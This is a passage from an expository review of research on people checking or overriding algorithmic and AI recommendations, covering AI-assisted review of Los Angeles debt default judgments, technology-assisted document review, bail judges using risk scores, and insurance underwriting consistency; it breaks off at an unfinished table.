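Other omissions make people perform better in experiments than they would at work. Laboratory profiles are short and consistent, and contain only relevant facts. Judges also receive police reports, victims' statements and unstructured clinical assessments, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out contain a good deal of noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also suspect that immediate feedback inflated the results of a well-known 2018 experiment in which lay people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. That explanation remains uncertain, because feedback made no visible difference to participants' predictions in a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues.

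Experience probably matters too. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) warns that crowdworkers are not representative of experts, and that they only make predictions, while a judge has to make a decision. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants gained or lost at most 50 pence on a case. A judge who releases someone may have to answer for what that person does next, and is much less likely to hear about someone who was jailed needlessly. That could make the judge read the file more carefully, or detain more people whatever the file contains.

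## Experiments on legal document review

Most of the laboratory participants had to predict someone's behavior from a few facts. When a lawyer checks a case file, the answer is usually in the file, where another person can look it up, so an AI's mistakes should be easier to catch. Researchers have tested this with real files and legally trained people.

### Debt cases in Los Angeles

If a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without a trial. Defendants respond in only 6% of the debt collection cases filed at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so in most cases nobody but the court checks the creditor's papers. The court gets up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year. The files average 55 pages, and Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate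 that the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. A lawyer trained law students to check the files. Three students labeled each case independently, and the majority decided the label. In 4% of cases, they found defects that should have barred judgment, such as a lawsuit filed after the four-year time limit. In 10%, they found inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and in 32%, they found errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. In a sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although six had defects that should have barred judgment.

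The researchers then worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant, which processes a file in five steps:

1. Software converts the scanned pages to text, keeping tables intact, and stores each page separately.
2. For each legal check, it retrieves the four or ten pages that best match a prepared query.
3. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, picks out the quotes and tables that bear on the check.
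4. Text-matching software looks for each quote in the original file and discards any it can't find.
5. GPT-4.1 uses the remaining quotes to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and citations.

The reviewer can open each citation to see the original page, usually with the passage highlighted. The fourth step stops invented quotes from reaching the reviewer, but it doesn't help if the second step retrieves the wrong pages.

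### The trial with law students

Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training designed with a court attorney, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups had the files, a checklist of requirements and ten minutes per case, but only one group saw the assistant's recommendations and citations. The table gives the accuracy for each requirement, based on 204 case reviews per group.

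| Requirement | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and suit filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
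| Amount requested is consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The assistant raised the students' accuracy by an average of 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by 25.9%, or about 13 seconds. Both effects were statistically significant.

The evidence that the students added anything to the assistant is weaker. On six requirements, students with the assistant were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone, and on the seventh they were two points less accurate. Worledge and colleagues did not find the overall advantage statistically significant. One point is only about two of the 204 reviews. The reference answers were also uncertain, since the labelers agreed on the payment-date requirement only 88% of the time before the majority vote.

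The published rates imply that, over 1,428 decisions (204 reviews of seven requirements each), the students made 167 errors alone and 91 with the assistant, while the assistant alone made 106. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, or at least 54. Since the students still made only 15 fewer errors than the assistant, they must also have replaced at least 39 of its correct recommendations, about 3%, with wrong answers.

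Worledge and colleagues looked for over-reliance by counting the wrong recommendations that students accepted on cases where students without the assistant had answered correctly. Most requirements had such cases, but only a few each. The students gained more from accepting correct recommendations than they lost through over-reliance.

Few of the decisions involved a real defect, which makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. There were 89, so someone who approved everything without opening a file would have been right 93.8% of the time, about the same as the students with the assistant. That person would also have missed every defect, so it helps to separate the two kinds of error:

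| | Human alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| Valid items rejected, out of 1,339 | 145 | 77 |

Most of the improvement came from rejecting fewer valid items. Students with the assistant caught eight more defects, six of which concerned whether the amount requested was consistent with the complaint. That was the only requirement on which these students were less accurate than the assistant alone. Worledge and colleagues warn that there were too few defects to draw firm conclusions about how well either group caught them.

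### How the trial differed from the court

Students without the assistant rejected eight of the 11 cases with defects that should have barred judgment, while the court had rejected none of the six such cases in its sample. The students had an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks, and more than twice as much time. A checklist and a few more minutes might help the court as much as the assistant would. However, the unaided students also mistakenly found barring defects in 18% of the cases that had none.

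With only four minutes, unaided reviewers would probably miss more defects, which would make the assistant more valuable. But reviewers using the assistant would have less time to open its citations, so they might do no better than the assistant alone. The ten-minute limit may also have affected the results, because the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. A student who ran out of time before reaching a defect was counted as having missed it.

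The students were new to the task and used the assistant for one session. Court attorneys who handle hundreds of these cases might catch more of its errors, or might stop looking for them after months of mostly correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court to find out.

Newer models also outperform GPT-4.1. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a problem that researchers had earlier given to 61 US federal judges, about which state's law governs a car accident. GPT-5 made no errors, while the judges departed from the legally correct answer significantly more often. Finding facts in a scanned file is a different task, but a better model would probably make fewer errors there too. If the assistant had made 30 errors instead of 106, and the students had still changed 39 right recommendations to wrong ones, their review would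 have lowered accuracy even if they had corrected all 30 errors.

### Why citations might help

A citation can help a reviewer in two ways. If the assistant reports a payment date in the complaint but the quoted sentence doesn't give one, the reviewer can correct the error without searching 55 pages, which raises *c* in the override formula. If a reviewer has overlooked the date and is about to reject a valid case, the citation shows where the date is, which lowers *w*.

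The results fit this explanation. Students rejected about half as many valid items when they had the assistant, and their accuracy improved most on requirements that meant searching many pages for a fact. Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut review time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

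Citations are less useful for finding what the AI left out. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes errors of commission, such as a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a missing fact. A reviewer can check for errors of commission against the record, but can find omissions only by redoing the work. In a debt case, a quote can prove that the complaint states a balance, but not that every other page is consistent with it or that a document is missing.

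The Los Angeles trial can't show how much the citations contributed, because every student with the assistant saw both recommendations and citations. A better test would randomly assign court attorneys to see recommendations, citations, both, or neither. The researchers could plant errors of commission and omission, then count how many of each kind the attorneys corrected and how many correct recommendations they wrongly changed.

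### Technology-assisted review in litigation

Lawyers have used a different two-stage system, called technology-assisted review, for much longer. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over documents that are "responsive", meaning that they fall within the other side's requests. To find them, people read part of the collection, and software uses their decisions to rank or label the rest.

*Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a common version of technology-assisted review. The reviewer starts with a short query or one relevant document, and the software finds others that are likely to be relevant. It learns from each of the reviewer's decisions and keeps choosing documents until people have reviewed substantially all of the relevant ones. The software can therefore rank a relevant document so low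 that nobody reads it or notices the mistake.

Lawyers judge a document review by its recall, the share of all responsive documents that it finds, and its precision, the share of the documents it selects that are responsive. People often misjudge their own recall. In a 1985 study, paralegals searching by keyword believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents but had found 20%.

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared manual review by lawyers and law students with review by two teams that used technology. The study used five mock requests for documents and a collection of 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company. In the teams using technology, people read an average of only 1.9% of the collection for each request.

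| Average over five requests | Technology-assisted | Review by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in precision was statistically significant, but the difference in recall was not. For two of the requests, Grossman and Cormack examined 211 responsive documents that the manual reviewers had missed. They judged 4% of these to be debatable and 65% to be plain mistakes, such as rejecting an email that said "I'll be shredding" when the request was about destroying documents.

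This comparison shows what the software added to human review, so it doesn't show whether human review made the software more accurate. The sample also wasn't typical of the technology, because Grossman and Cormack chose the two teams out of eleven that they thought most likely to beat manual review, and one was Cormack's own.

A later evaluation compared automatic selection with methods in which people helped the software choose. In *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest report that in 2016 the automatic method scored 0.71, while two human-assisted efforts scored 0.67 and 0.51. The score is the level at which recall and precision are equal. The researchers investigated whether chance and other factors had distorted the comparison, so the result is only weak evidence that human help made selection worse.

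### Estimating what a review missed

Counting the responsive documents in a large collection would require reading all of it, so lawyers estimate recall from a sample. One method is to sample only the discarded documents. Suppose reviewers have found 3,000 responsive documents and the software has discarded 90,000 unread. If lawyers read 1,000 of those at random and find five responsive ones, the review probably missed about 450, and estimated recall is 3,000 out of 3,450, or 87%.

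That calculation assumes the reviewers were right about everything they read. If they had also wrongly rejected 1,000 responsive documents, recall would be only 67%, and the sample would not reveal it. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* points out that the people checking the sample may also be biased, because they know that earlier reviewers or the software rejected every document in it. A random sample from the whole collection avoids both problems if the person checking it doesn't know the earlier decisions.

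In a 2026 study, the law firm Redgrave had 24 people review 45,004 documents from opioid litigation with active-learning software. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the team's standard check of the discarded documents put recall at 100%, but a random sample of the whole set put it at 64%. The standard check couldn't detect responsive documents that reviewers had read and rejected.

### Language models against a review team

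Redgrave also ran the documents through Relativity's aiR for Review, a tool based on a language model. An expert who didn't know either result coded a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. *Results Are In*, by Redgrave's co-managing partner, Keeling, gives the main results on Relativity's website. The document counts below follow from the published rates.

| | Active learning, then reviewers | Language model alone |
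|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found, out of 73 | 47 | 64 |
| Other documents selected | 73 | 160 |
| Recall | 64% | 88% |
| Precision | 39% | 29% |
| Staff time for the whole set | 1,123 hours | 18 hours |

The language model found 17 more responsive documents in the sample but also selected 87 more that the expert considered irrelevant.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed the data and objected that only one of the columns includes a human filter. The active-learning software had shown the reviewers 97% of the responsive documents, though they had to read about three quarters of the collection to see them. The reviewers had read and rejected most of the missing responsive documents.

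They also calculated what would have happened if the same reviewers had made the final decision on the language model's selections. Recall would have fallen from 88% to 59.5%, a loss of about 21 of the 64 responsive documents. The reviewers would also have removed at least 84 of the 160 irrelevant documents, because they wrongly coded only about 76 documents in the whole sample as responsive, judged against the expert's coding. That is at least four irrelevant documents removed for every responsive one lost. A party worried about handing over too much might accept that, but a lawyer looking for one decisive email probably wouldn't.

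These figures all depend on one expert's judgment. He later re-reviewed 151 documents that he had marked as not responsive but the language model had selected. This time he saw the model's reasons and citations, and he changed ten of his decisions. Keeling presents this as the AI helping him find what he had missed. Cameron replies that nobody checked whether the expert was corrected or merely persuaded, and that Redgrave didn't test whether the AI's reasons could also have led him to reject documents he had marked as responsive. A second expert could settle both points by judging disagreements of each kind without knowing which answer came from the AI.

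Reviewers commonly disagree. Researchers measure their overlap by dividing the number of documents both reviewers mark responsive by the number that at least one does. Cormack and Grossman found an overlap of 32% between the Redgrave reviewers and the expert, and cite figures of 16% to 35% for other professional reviewers. An older machine-learning method of their own, trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, had a slightly higher overlap with the expert, at 36%. It also performed about as well as the language model, so the 2026 result doesn't show that lawyers need a language model to replace the human filter.

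The choice of reference answer may also help explain why the same tool did much better in another test. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues ran aiR on 1,600 documents from a real legal matter and report 89% recall and 85% precision. They compared its results with the original human reviewers' coding, so whenever the AI was right and the reviewer was wrong, the result counted against the AI.

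### Lawyers and law students using AI

Several recent tests compared language models with legal professionals but had no group using both:

- *Contract gaps.* *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that lawyers correctly predicted how to fill gaps in contracts nearly 60% of the time, far less often than the leading models. In one of the three disputes, though, the models only matched lay readers and law students.
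- *Legal bills.* Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *Better Bill GPT*, had models and people check invoices line by line against billing rules. The best models scored 81% on a measure that combines precision and recall, and the best group of people scored 43%. The researchers work for Onit, which sells legal software.

As with any comparison of averages, these results can't show whether a lawyer would improve on the AI.

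Most trials with law students have not tested the AI working alone. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources. The 127 students did better work with both tools on four of six assignments, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Schwarcz and colleagues also found that Vincent AI did not increase the number of invented details. These trials show that AI improved students' work on some tasks (augmentation), but they can't show whether students using AI outperform both students alone and AI alone (synergy).

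In another trial, about 100 law students wrote a legal memo and then revised it with AI. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that weaker drafts often improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. Good writers may have accepted bad suggestions. Luck could also explain some of the pattern, because a draft that gets a high or low grade partly by chance tends to get a grade closer to the average next time, even if the revision changes nothing important. Every student revised with AI, so there was no comparison group for measuring how much luck contributed.

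In a 2025 benchmark of contract drafting, people using AI did better on average than either people or AI alone. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025) gives the share of drafts judged reliable as 56.7% for people alone, 57% for AI alone and 61.5% for people using AI. But the figure for AI alone is an average over 13 tools. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%, well above the average for people using AI. The best lawyer reached 70%. With 30 drafting tasks, the gap between the best tool and the best lawyer is one contract, and picking the best tool after seeing the scores overstates how well it would do on another 30.

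## Bail judges who can overrule a risk score

A bail judge has to predict what a person will do, whereas a lawyer checking a debt file can look up the right answer. The score may be more accurate than the judge, or the judge may know something the score leaves out. The best studies seem to conflict. In Dane County, the judge made fewer of some kinds of mistakes than the formula would have made alone, but in a larger city most judges did worse than their court's formula.

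### The scores judges see

The PSA uses simple arithmetic, not modern AI, and its nine factors leave out race and gender. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the points for each factor seem to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with the results rounded to whole numbers so people could add them.

Pretrial tools like the PSA rank defendants only moderately well, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73. More advanced software may not do much better, because machine learning gains most from rich data such as images and text, and courts record only a few facts about each defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found just one criminal justice agency, Pennsylvania's parole board, using an advanced machine-learning model to assess risk.

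People also influence the score before the judge sees it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, most of them officers and supervisors at the agencies that prepare the scores. One PSA factor is a prior violent conviction, but local criminal codes don't say which crimes count, so counties classify them differently. Virginia uses another tool, which requires an interview in jail. Officers there suspected that jail staff, to avoid arranging the interview, sometimes reported that a defendant had declined it. A public defender told Riley that courts hold a missing score against the defendant if a note says he was uncooperative. A judge who follows a score may therefore be relying on another person's judgment as well as on the formula.

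### What the score adds to the judge

In the Dane County trial, the judge did not see the PSA in a randomly chosen half of the 1,891 cases. The table is calculated from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published.

| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
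| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The recommendation led the judge to impose cash bail on different defendants, but on about the same number of them. Better targeting would have reduced the judge's errors, but they didn't change significantly for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests, or among men, women, white or non-white defendants. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the interim data cover only about 40% of the cases enrolled. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

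They also looked for a rule for when to show the judge the PSA. The best one they found showed it only when the violence flag was set and both other scores were fairly high. It would have cut the error rate for new arrests by about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

Recommendations can have a larger effect on close cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Albright argues that this happens because a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the tool's advice can point to that advice if the person is arrested again. The judge might then release more people without learning anything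 about their risk.

Such effects may also fade. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites a study of Kentucky in which judges' use of a tool rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when administrators' support for it declined. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 22 studies in which incarceration and reoffending were both somewhat lower where courts used risk tools, but the reviewers considered more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias.

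### What the judge adds to the score

Following the PSA alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the Dane County judge's decisions did. Whether that made the formula worse overall depends on the outcome and on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a mistaken release. For new violent arrests, the formula was clearly worse even with the two errors weighted equally. For missed court dates, it was clearly worse only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court. For new arrests of any kind, the threshold was 1.78. According to the introduction to the 2024 version of the paper, the formula was also significantly worse for missed court dates with equal weights, but the detailed results don't support this. The formula was not clearly better than the judge at any weighting of needless cash bail from 0.01 to 100 times that of a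 mistaken release.

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same test on the language model Llama 3. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts that the PSA uses, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It would also have imposed needless cash bail much more often than the judge in every group of defendants, with no significant difference in how often it released people who were then arrested. However, Llama 3 is now well behind newer models, and the instructions told it to impose cash bail if the risks were "too high" without defining that. A different instruction might have made it more lenient. The test also gave the model no police report or account of the hearing, which a language model could have read, unlike a points formula.

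Angelova and colleagues found nearly the opposite in 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own points formula recommends detention for anyone with the highest score for new arrests, about 16% of defendants. Judges often overrode it. Of the defendants it marked for detention, 54% went free before trial, and 12% of those it marked for release were held.

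Using the comparison of strict and lenient judges described earlier, Angelova and colleagues estimated that about 90% of judges did worse than the formula would have at the same release rate, meaning that more of the people they released missed court or were arrested. The other 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The later version of the paper, in the *Review of Economic Studies*, gives the same 90% and 10%.

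The 90% figure changes little under other methods. With the more cautious bounds described earlier, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the formula. Weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society gave a figure of 91%. A larger share of judges, 95%, did worse than a machine-learning model trained on the same facts, but misconduct under that model was only 0.4 percentage points lower than under the simple formula.

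They also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This finding is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 97%. It arises because 15.9% of released defendants missed court or were arrested, while the estimate for releasing everyone is only 14.7%. The judges released 83% of defendants, so if both figures are right, only about 9% of those detained would have missed court or been arrested if released. An error of one percentage point in the 14.7% estimate would change that 9% by about six points.

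Two other studies used a single set of bail records to compare judges with machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize both:

- Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. These are simulations of an algorithm deciding alone, and they depend on assumptions about people whom even the most lenient judges jailed.
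- Rambachan (2024) made weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only the kinds of case where they make those mistakes would improve decisions. Whether it should decide every case depends on how one weighs jail against misconduct.

No judge in these studies saw the algorithm's advice, so the studies show that there were mistakes to correct, but not whether a judge reviewing that advice would correct them.

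*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, compares judges who already had a tool's advice. About 15% of the judges followed its release recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who often followed them released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did, but recidivism was no different among the defendants assigned to the two groups. The stricter judges therefore seem to have detained many people without improving public safety. However, judges who follow a tool may differ from the others in ways that also affect reoffending, such as the conditions they attach to release.

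The trade-off looked different at sentencing, where Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a tool that Virginia introduced to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that always following the tool would have shortened sentences and reduced incarceration but slightly increased reoffending. They assumed that the people judges imprisoned would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had used information the score didn't capture to imprison the more dangerous offenders, the true increase in reoffending would have been larger than estimated.

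### Why the judge won in one court and lost in another

The Dane County trial compared the judge with the formula at the court's threshold, while Angelova and colleagues matched the threshold to each judge's release rate. A judge can make better decisions than a formula recommends and still rank people by risk less accurately than the formula does.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss court if released. The formula recommends detaining 350 people, and the judge detains 250.

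| Who decides | Detained | Detained needlessly | Released and missed court | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, at the court's threshold | 350 | 240 | 90 | 330 |
| Judge | 250 | 180 | 130 | 310 |
| Formula, detaining as many as the judge | 250 | 165 | 115 | 280 |

The judge makes 20 fewer errors than the formula does at the court's threshold. If the court changed the threshold so that the formula detained as many people as the judge, the formula would make 30 fewer errors than the judge.

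Something like this could have happened in Dane County, where the PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judge imposed it on about 25%. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent offense. If that is roughly the share who would have been arrested on a signature bond, the PSA was wrong for at least 31% of defendants and the judge for at least 20%, no matter how well either ranked defendants by risk. A judge who never imposed cash bail would have been wrong for only 5%. Much of the judge's advantage on violent crime therefore came from being more lenient. A fairer test of the judge's skill would adjust the PSA's threshold so that it also recommended cash bail for 25% of defendants, but Ben-Michael and colleagues don't report such a test.

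The same point explains why following a tool could do harm in Dane County but not in the RAND study. Dane County's formula was harsher than the judge, so following it more closely would have meant more cash bail. In the RAND study, Anwar and colleagues looked at recommendations to release people, so following them meant less detention.

The studies also differ in how they count a defendant who was given cash bail and paid it. The Dane County study counts this as a cash bail decision, and therefore as an error if he would have behaved well without bail, while the study of the mid-Atlantic city counts him as released.

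The judges and the information they had also differed. Angelova and colleagues found that 62 judges varied widely in ability, so Dane County's judge might resemble the best tenth of them. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. They would rarely have learned, for example, that a defendant had missed court because he was in hospital. Judges who hear from a lawyer before deciding have more chances to correct the formula, but also to be misled.

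### What the better judges did differently

The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the formula about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar ages, charges and records. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree made no significant difference to whether a judge was among the better ones. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

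To find out why one group of judges did better than the other, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts in the formula. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the formula. The better judges outperformed the model trained on their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that both groups used the facts in the formula in much the same way, but that information the formula lacked helped the better judges and misled the weaker ones.

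Several differences fit that explanation:

- *Details in the report.* Weaker judges were less likely to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, which say little about risk. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or flagged for aggravating factors, such as a threat to the community, which do predict misconduct.
- *Money bail.* Weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set it for defendants with the same score. The report contained no information about what a defendant could afford, so they may have jailed some low-risk people who couldn't pay and freed some high-risk people who could.
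- *Shocking cases.* Judges sometimes heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, weaker judges' release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while those of the better judges didn't change significantly.
- *Stated priorities.* In a survey about setting money bail, weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. Better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

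The better judges may also have prevented misconduct rather than predicted it more accurately. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial, and 9 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol. If supervision makes people more likely to come to court, a judge who orders it will have fewer missed hearings even if she is no better at judging who is risky. She would still improve on the formula, but a court could get the same benefit by adding supervision to the formula's recommendations.

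A court would find it hard to give discretion only to its best judges. The judges had only about 600 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues say that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to be reliable. Their "high-skill" group includes every judge with less than a 90% estimated chance of doing worse than the formula, so some judges in the group probably do worse than the formula. Ability does seem to last, however. Judges whose misconduct rates were predicted from their earlier cases to be one percentage point higher than the formula's had rates that were 0.69 points higher, on average, in their later cases.

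### Overrides that aren't predictions

All these comparisons treat an override as a prediction, but judges in New York City seem to override the city's tool for reasons that have little to do with what it predicts. The tool estimates whether a defendant will return to court, which is also what state law tells judges to focus on. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* reports what researchers at John Jay College found when they examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. "Release" here means release without bail or other conditions.

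| Charge | Cases where the tool recommended release | Share of those recommendations that judges followed |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 83% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |

Judges were much less likely to follow the recommendation when the charge was serious, even though the tool had rated these defendants likely to return to court. Many judges were probably thinking about public safety, or about how a release would look if it went wrong, so an override doesn't necessarily mean that the judge made a mistaken prediction about court attendance. The study didn't include interviews with judges or observation of hearings, so it can't show which motive mattered most.

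Other overrides look more like errors. Judges often rejected recommendations to release people with unstable housing, earlier warrants or earlier convictions, although the risk score already included these factors. Counting them again exaggerates the risk, and participants in Green and Chen's laboratory experiment did the same with prior arrests. Decisions also varied by borough. In nonviolent felony cases, judges followed 72% of release recommendations in the Bronx and around 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

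Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and found that they used scores selectively, often to justify a harsher decision. The judges had to get through heavy caseloads, protect the public while imposing the fewest restrictions, and follow the law under public scrutiny. Citing a high score helped them defend their decisions under these competing pressures. A judge who cites a score this way agrees with it without having relied on it to reach the decision.

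Judges' own estimates of how often they follow a tool may be unreliable too. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched a tool's recommendations. Agreement was far lower in New York's felony cases.

### Overrides and race

New York's tool recommended release for 87% of Black defendants, 88% of Hispanic defendants and 85% of white defendants. In violent felony cases, judges granted release to 26% of Black defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 43% of white defendants. Differences between charges within that broad category could explain some of the gap. Anwar and colleagues also found that racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the tool more often. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, Black offenders in Virginia tended to get longer sentences than white offenders when judges departed from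 the advice of that state's tool.

In Dane County, the judge's overrides seem to have helped non-white defendants. Measured by new arrests, the formula alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge in their cases, mostly by imposing needless cash bail. For white defendants, total errors did not differ significantly. When the judge could see the score, about 70% of overrides replaced cash bail with a signature bond. In New York, the tool recommended release in 88% of cases, so most overrides could only make the result harsher. The racial effect of overrides therefore depends partly on whether the tool is stricter or more lenient than the judges.

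Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested. About a third of judges had a smaller racial gap in release rates than the formula would have produced, and judges who were more accurate than the formula also tended to be fairer. Reacting to shocking cases is one error that can make judges both less accurate and less fair. After such a case, release rates for non-white defendants fell by 10 percentage points. The less accurate judges detained more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct among those they released.

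## Underwriters and lenders who can overrule a model

Underwriters, like judges, can overrule a model, but their employers usually limit how far they can depart from it. Claims can take years to show whether an underwriter was right, and a single policy can't show whether its price was fair.

### From application to price

Suppose a restaurant applies for liability insurance. Automated rules check that the application is complete and that the insurer covers restaurants. A model then scores the risk or suggests a premium. If the policy is small and the score is good, the software may issue a quote by itself. Otherwise a referral rule sends the file to an underwriter, who can accept the suggested price, change it, add conditions or turn the restaurant down.

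Larzelere (2021), in *The Cognitive and Emotional Reactions of Commercial Casualty Insurance Underwriters*, describes two limits on an underwriter's discretion. Written guidelines apply to a whole department and might allow discounts of up to 10%. A letter of authority sets what a particular underwriter may approve, depending on experience. An underwriter who thinks a restaurant deserves 15% off would have to persuade someone more senior.

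For this kind of policy, accuracy means how closely prices match losses. Insurers divide claims by premiums to get the loss ratio, so a group of policies that brings in $1 million and costs $600,000 in claims has a loss ratio of 60%. To test overrides, an insurer could take businesses that the model priced alike and compare those that got a 10% discount with those that didn't. If the discounted businesses' claims are more than 5% lower, the underwriters' price was closer to the losses, and if the difference is smaller, the model's was.

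Life insurers compare deaths with the number they expected when they set their prices. Because deaths vary by chance, an insurer would need about 270 expected deaths before an excess of 12% was statistically significant at the usual 95% level. If one policyholder in 1,000 dies each year, the insurer would have to follow 27,000 policies for ten years.

### How consistent underwriters are

An override makes the price depend partly on which underwriter gets the file. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021) describes an experiment that measured how much such judgments varied between employees at an insurance company. Executives wrote detailed descriptions of five typical cases for underwriters and five for claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. Each employee assessed two or three cases alone, without knowing that the study was about variability. For pairs of employees who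 had assessed the same case, the researchers divided the difference between their figures by the average of the two.

At one insurer, the median difference between underwriters judging the same case was 55%, and between adjusters it was 43%. At 55%, one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another about $16,700 for the same risk. Most of the company's executives had guessed 10% or less. Because the figures come from one company and ten written cases, other insurers' figures could be quite different. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise* suggests that insurers test their own underwriters and adjusters the same way.

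The experiment measured noise, the book's term for inconsistency, but not bias. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman defines bias as the average error and noise as the variability of the errors. Nobody knew the right prices for the ten cases, so the experiment couldn't show whether the underwriters charged too much or too little on average.

A model that gives the same answer to the same application has no noise of this kind, but it can be biased. In the table's example, the right premium is $13,000 and the model always suggests $10,000. The typical error is the square root of bias² + noise².

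| Who sets the price | Two underwriters' quotes | Bias | Noise | Typical error |
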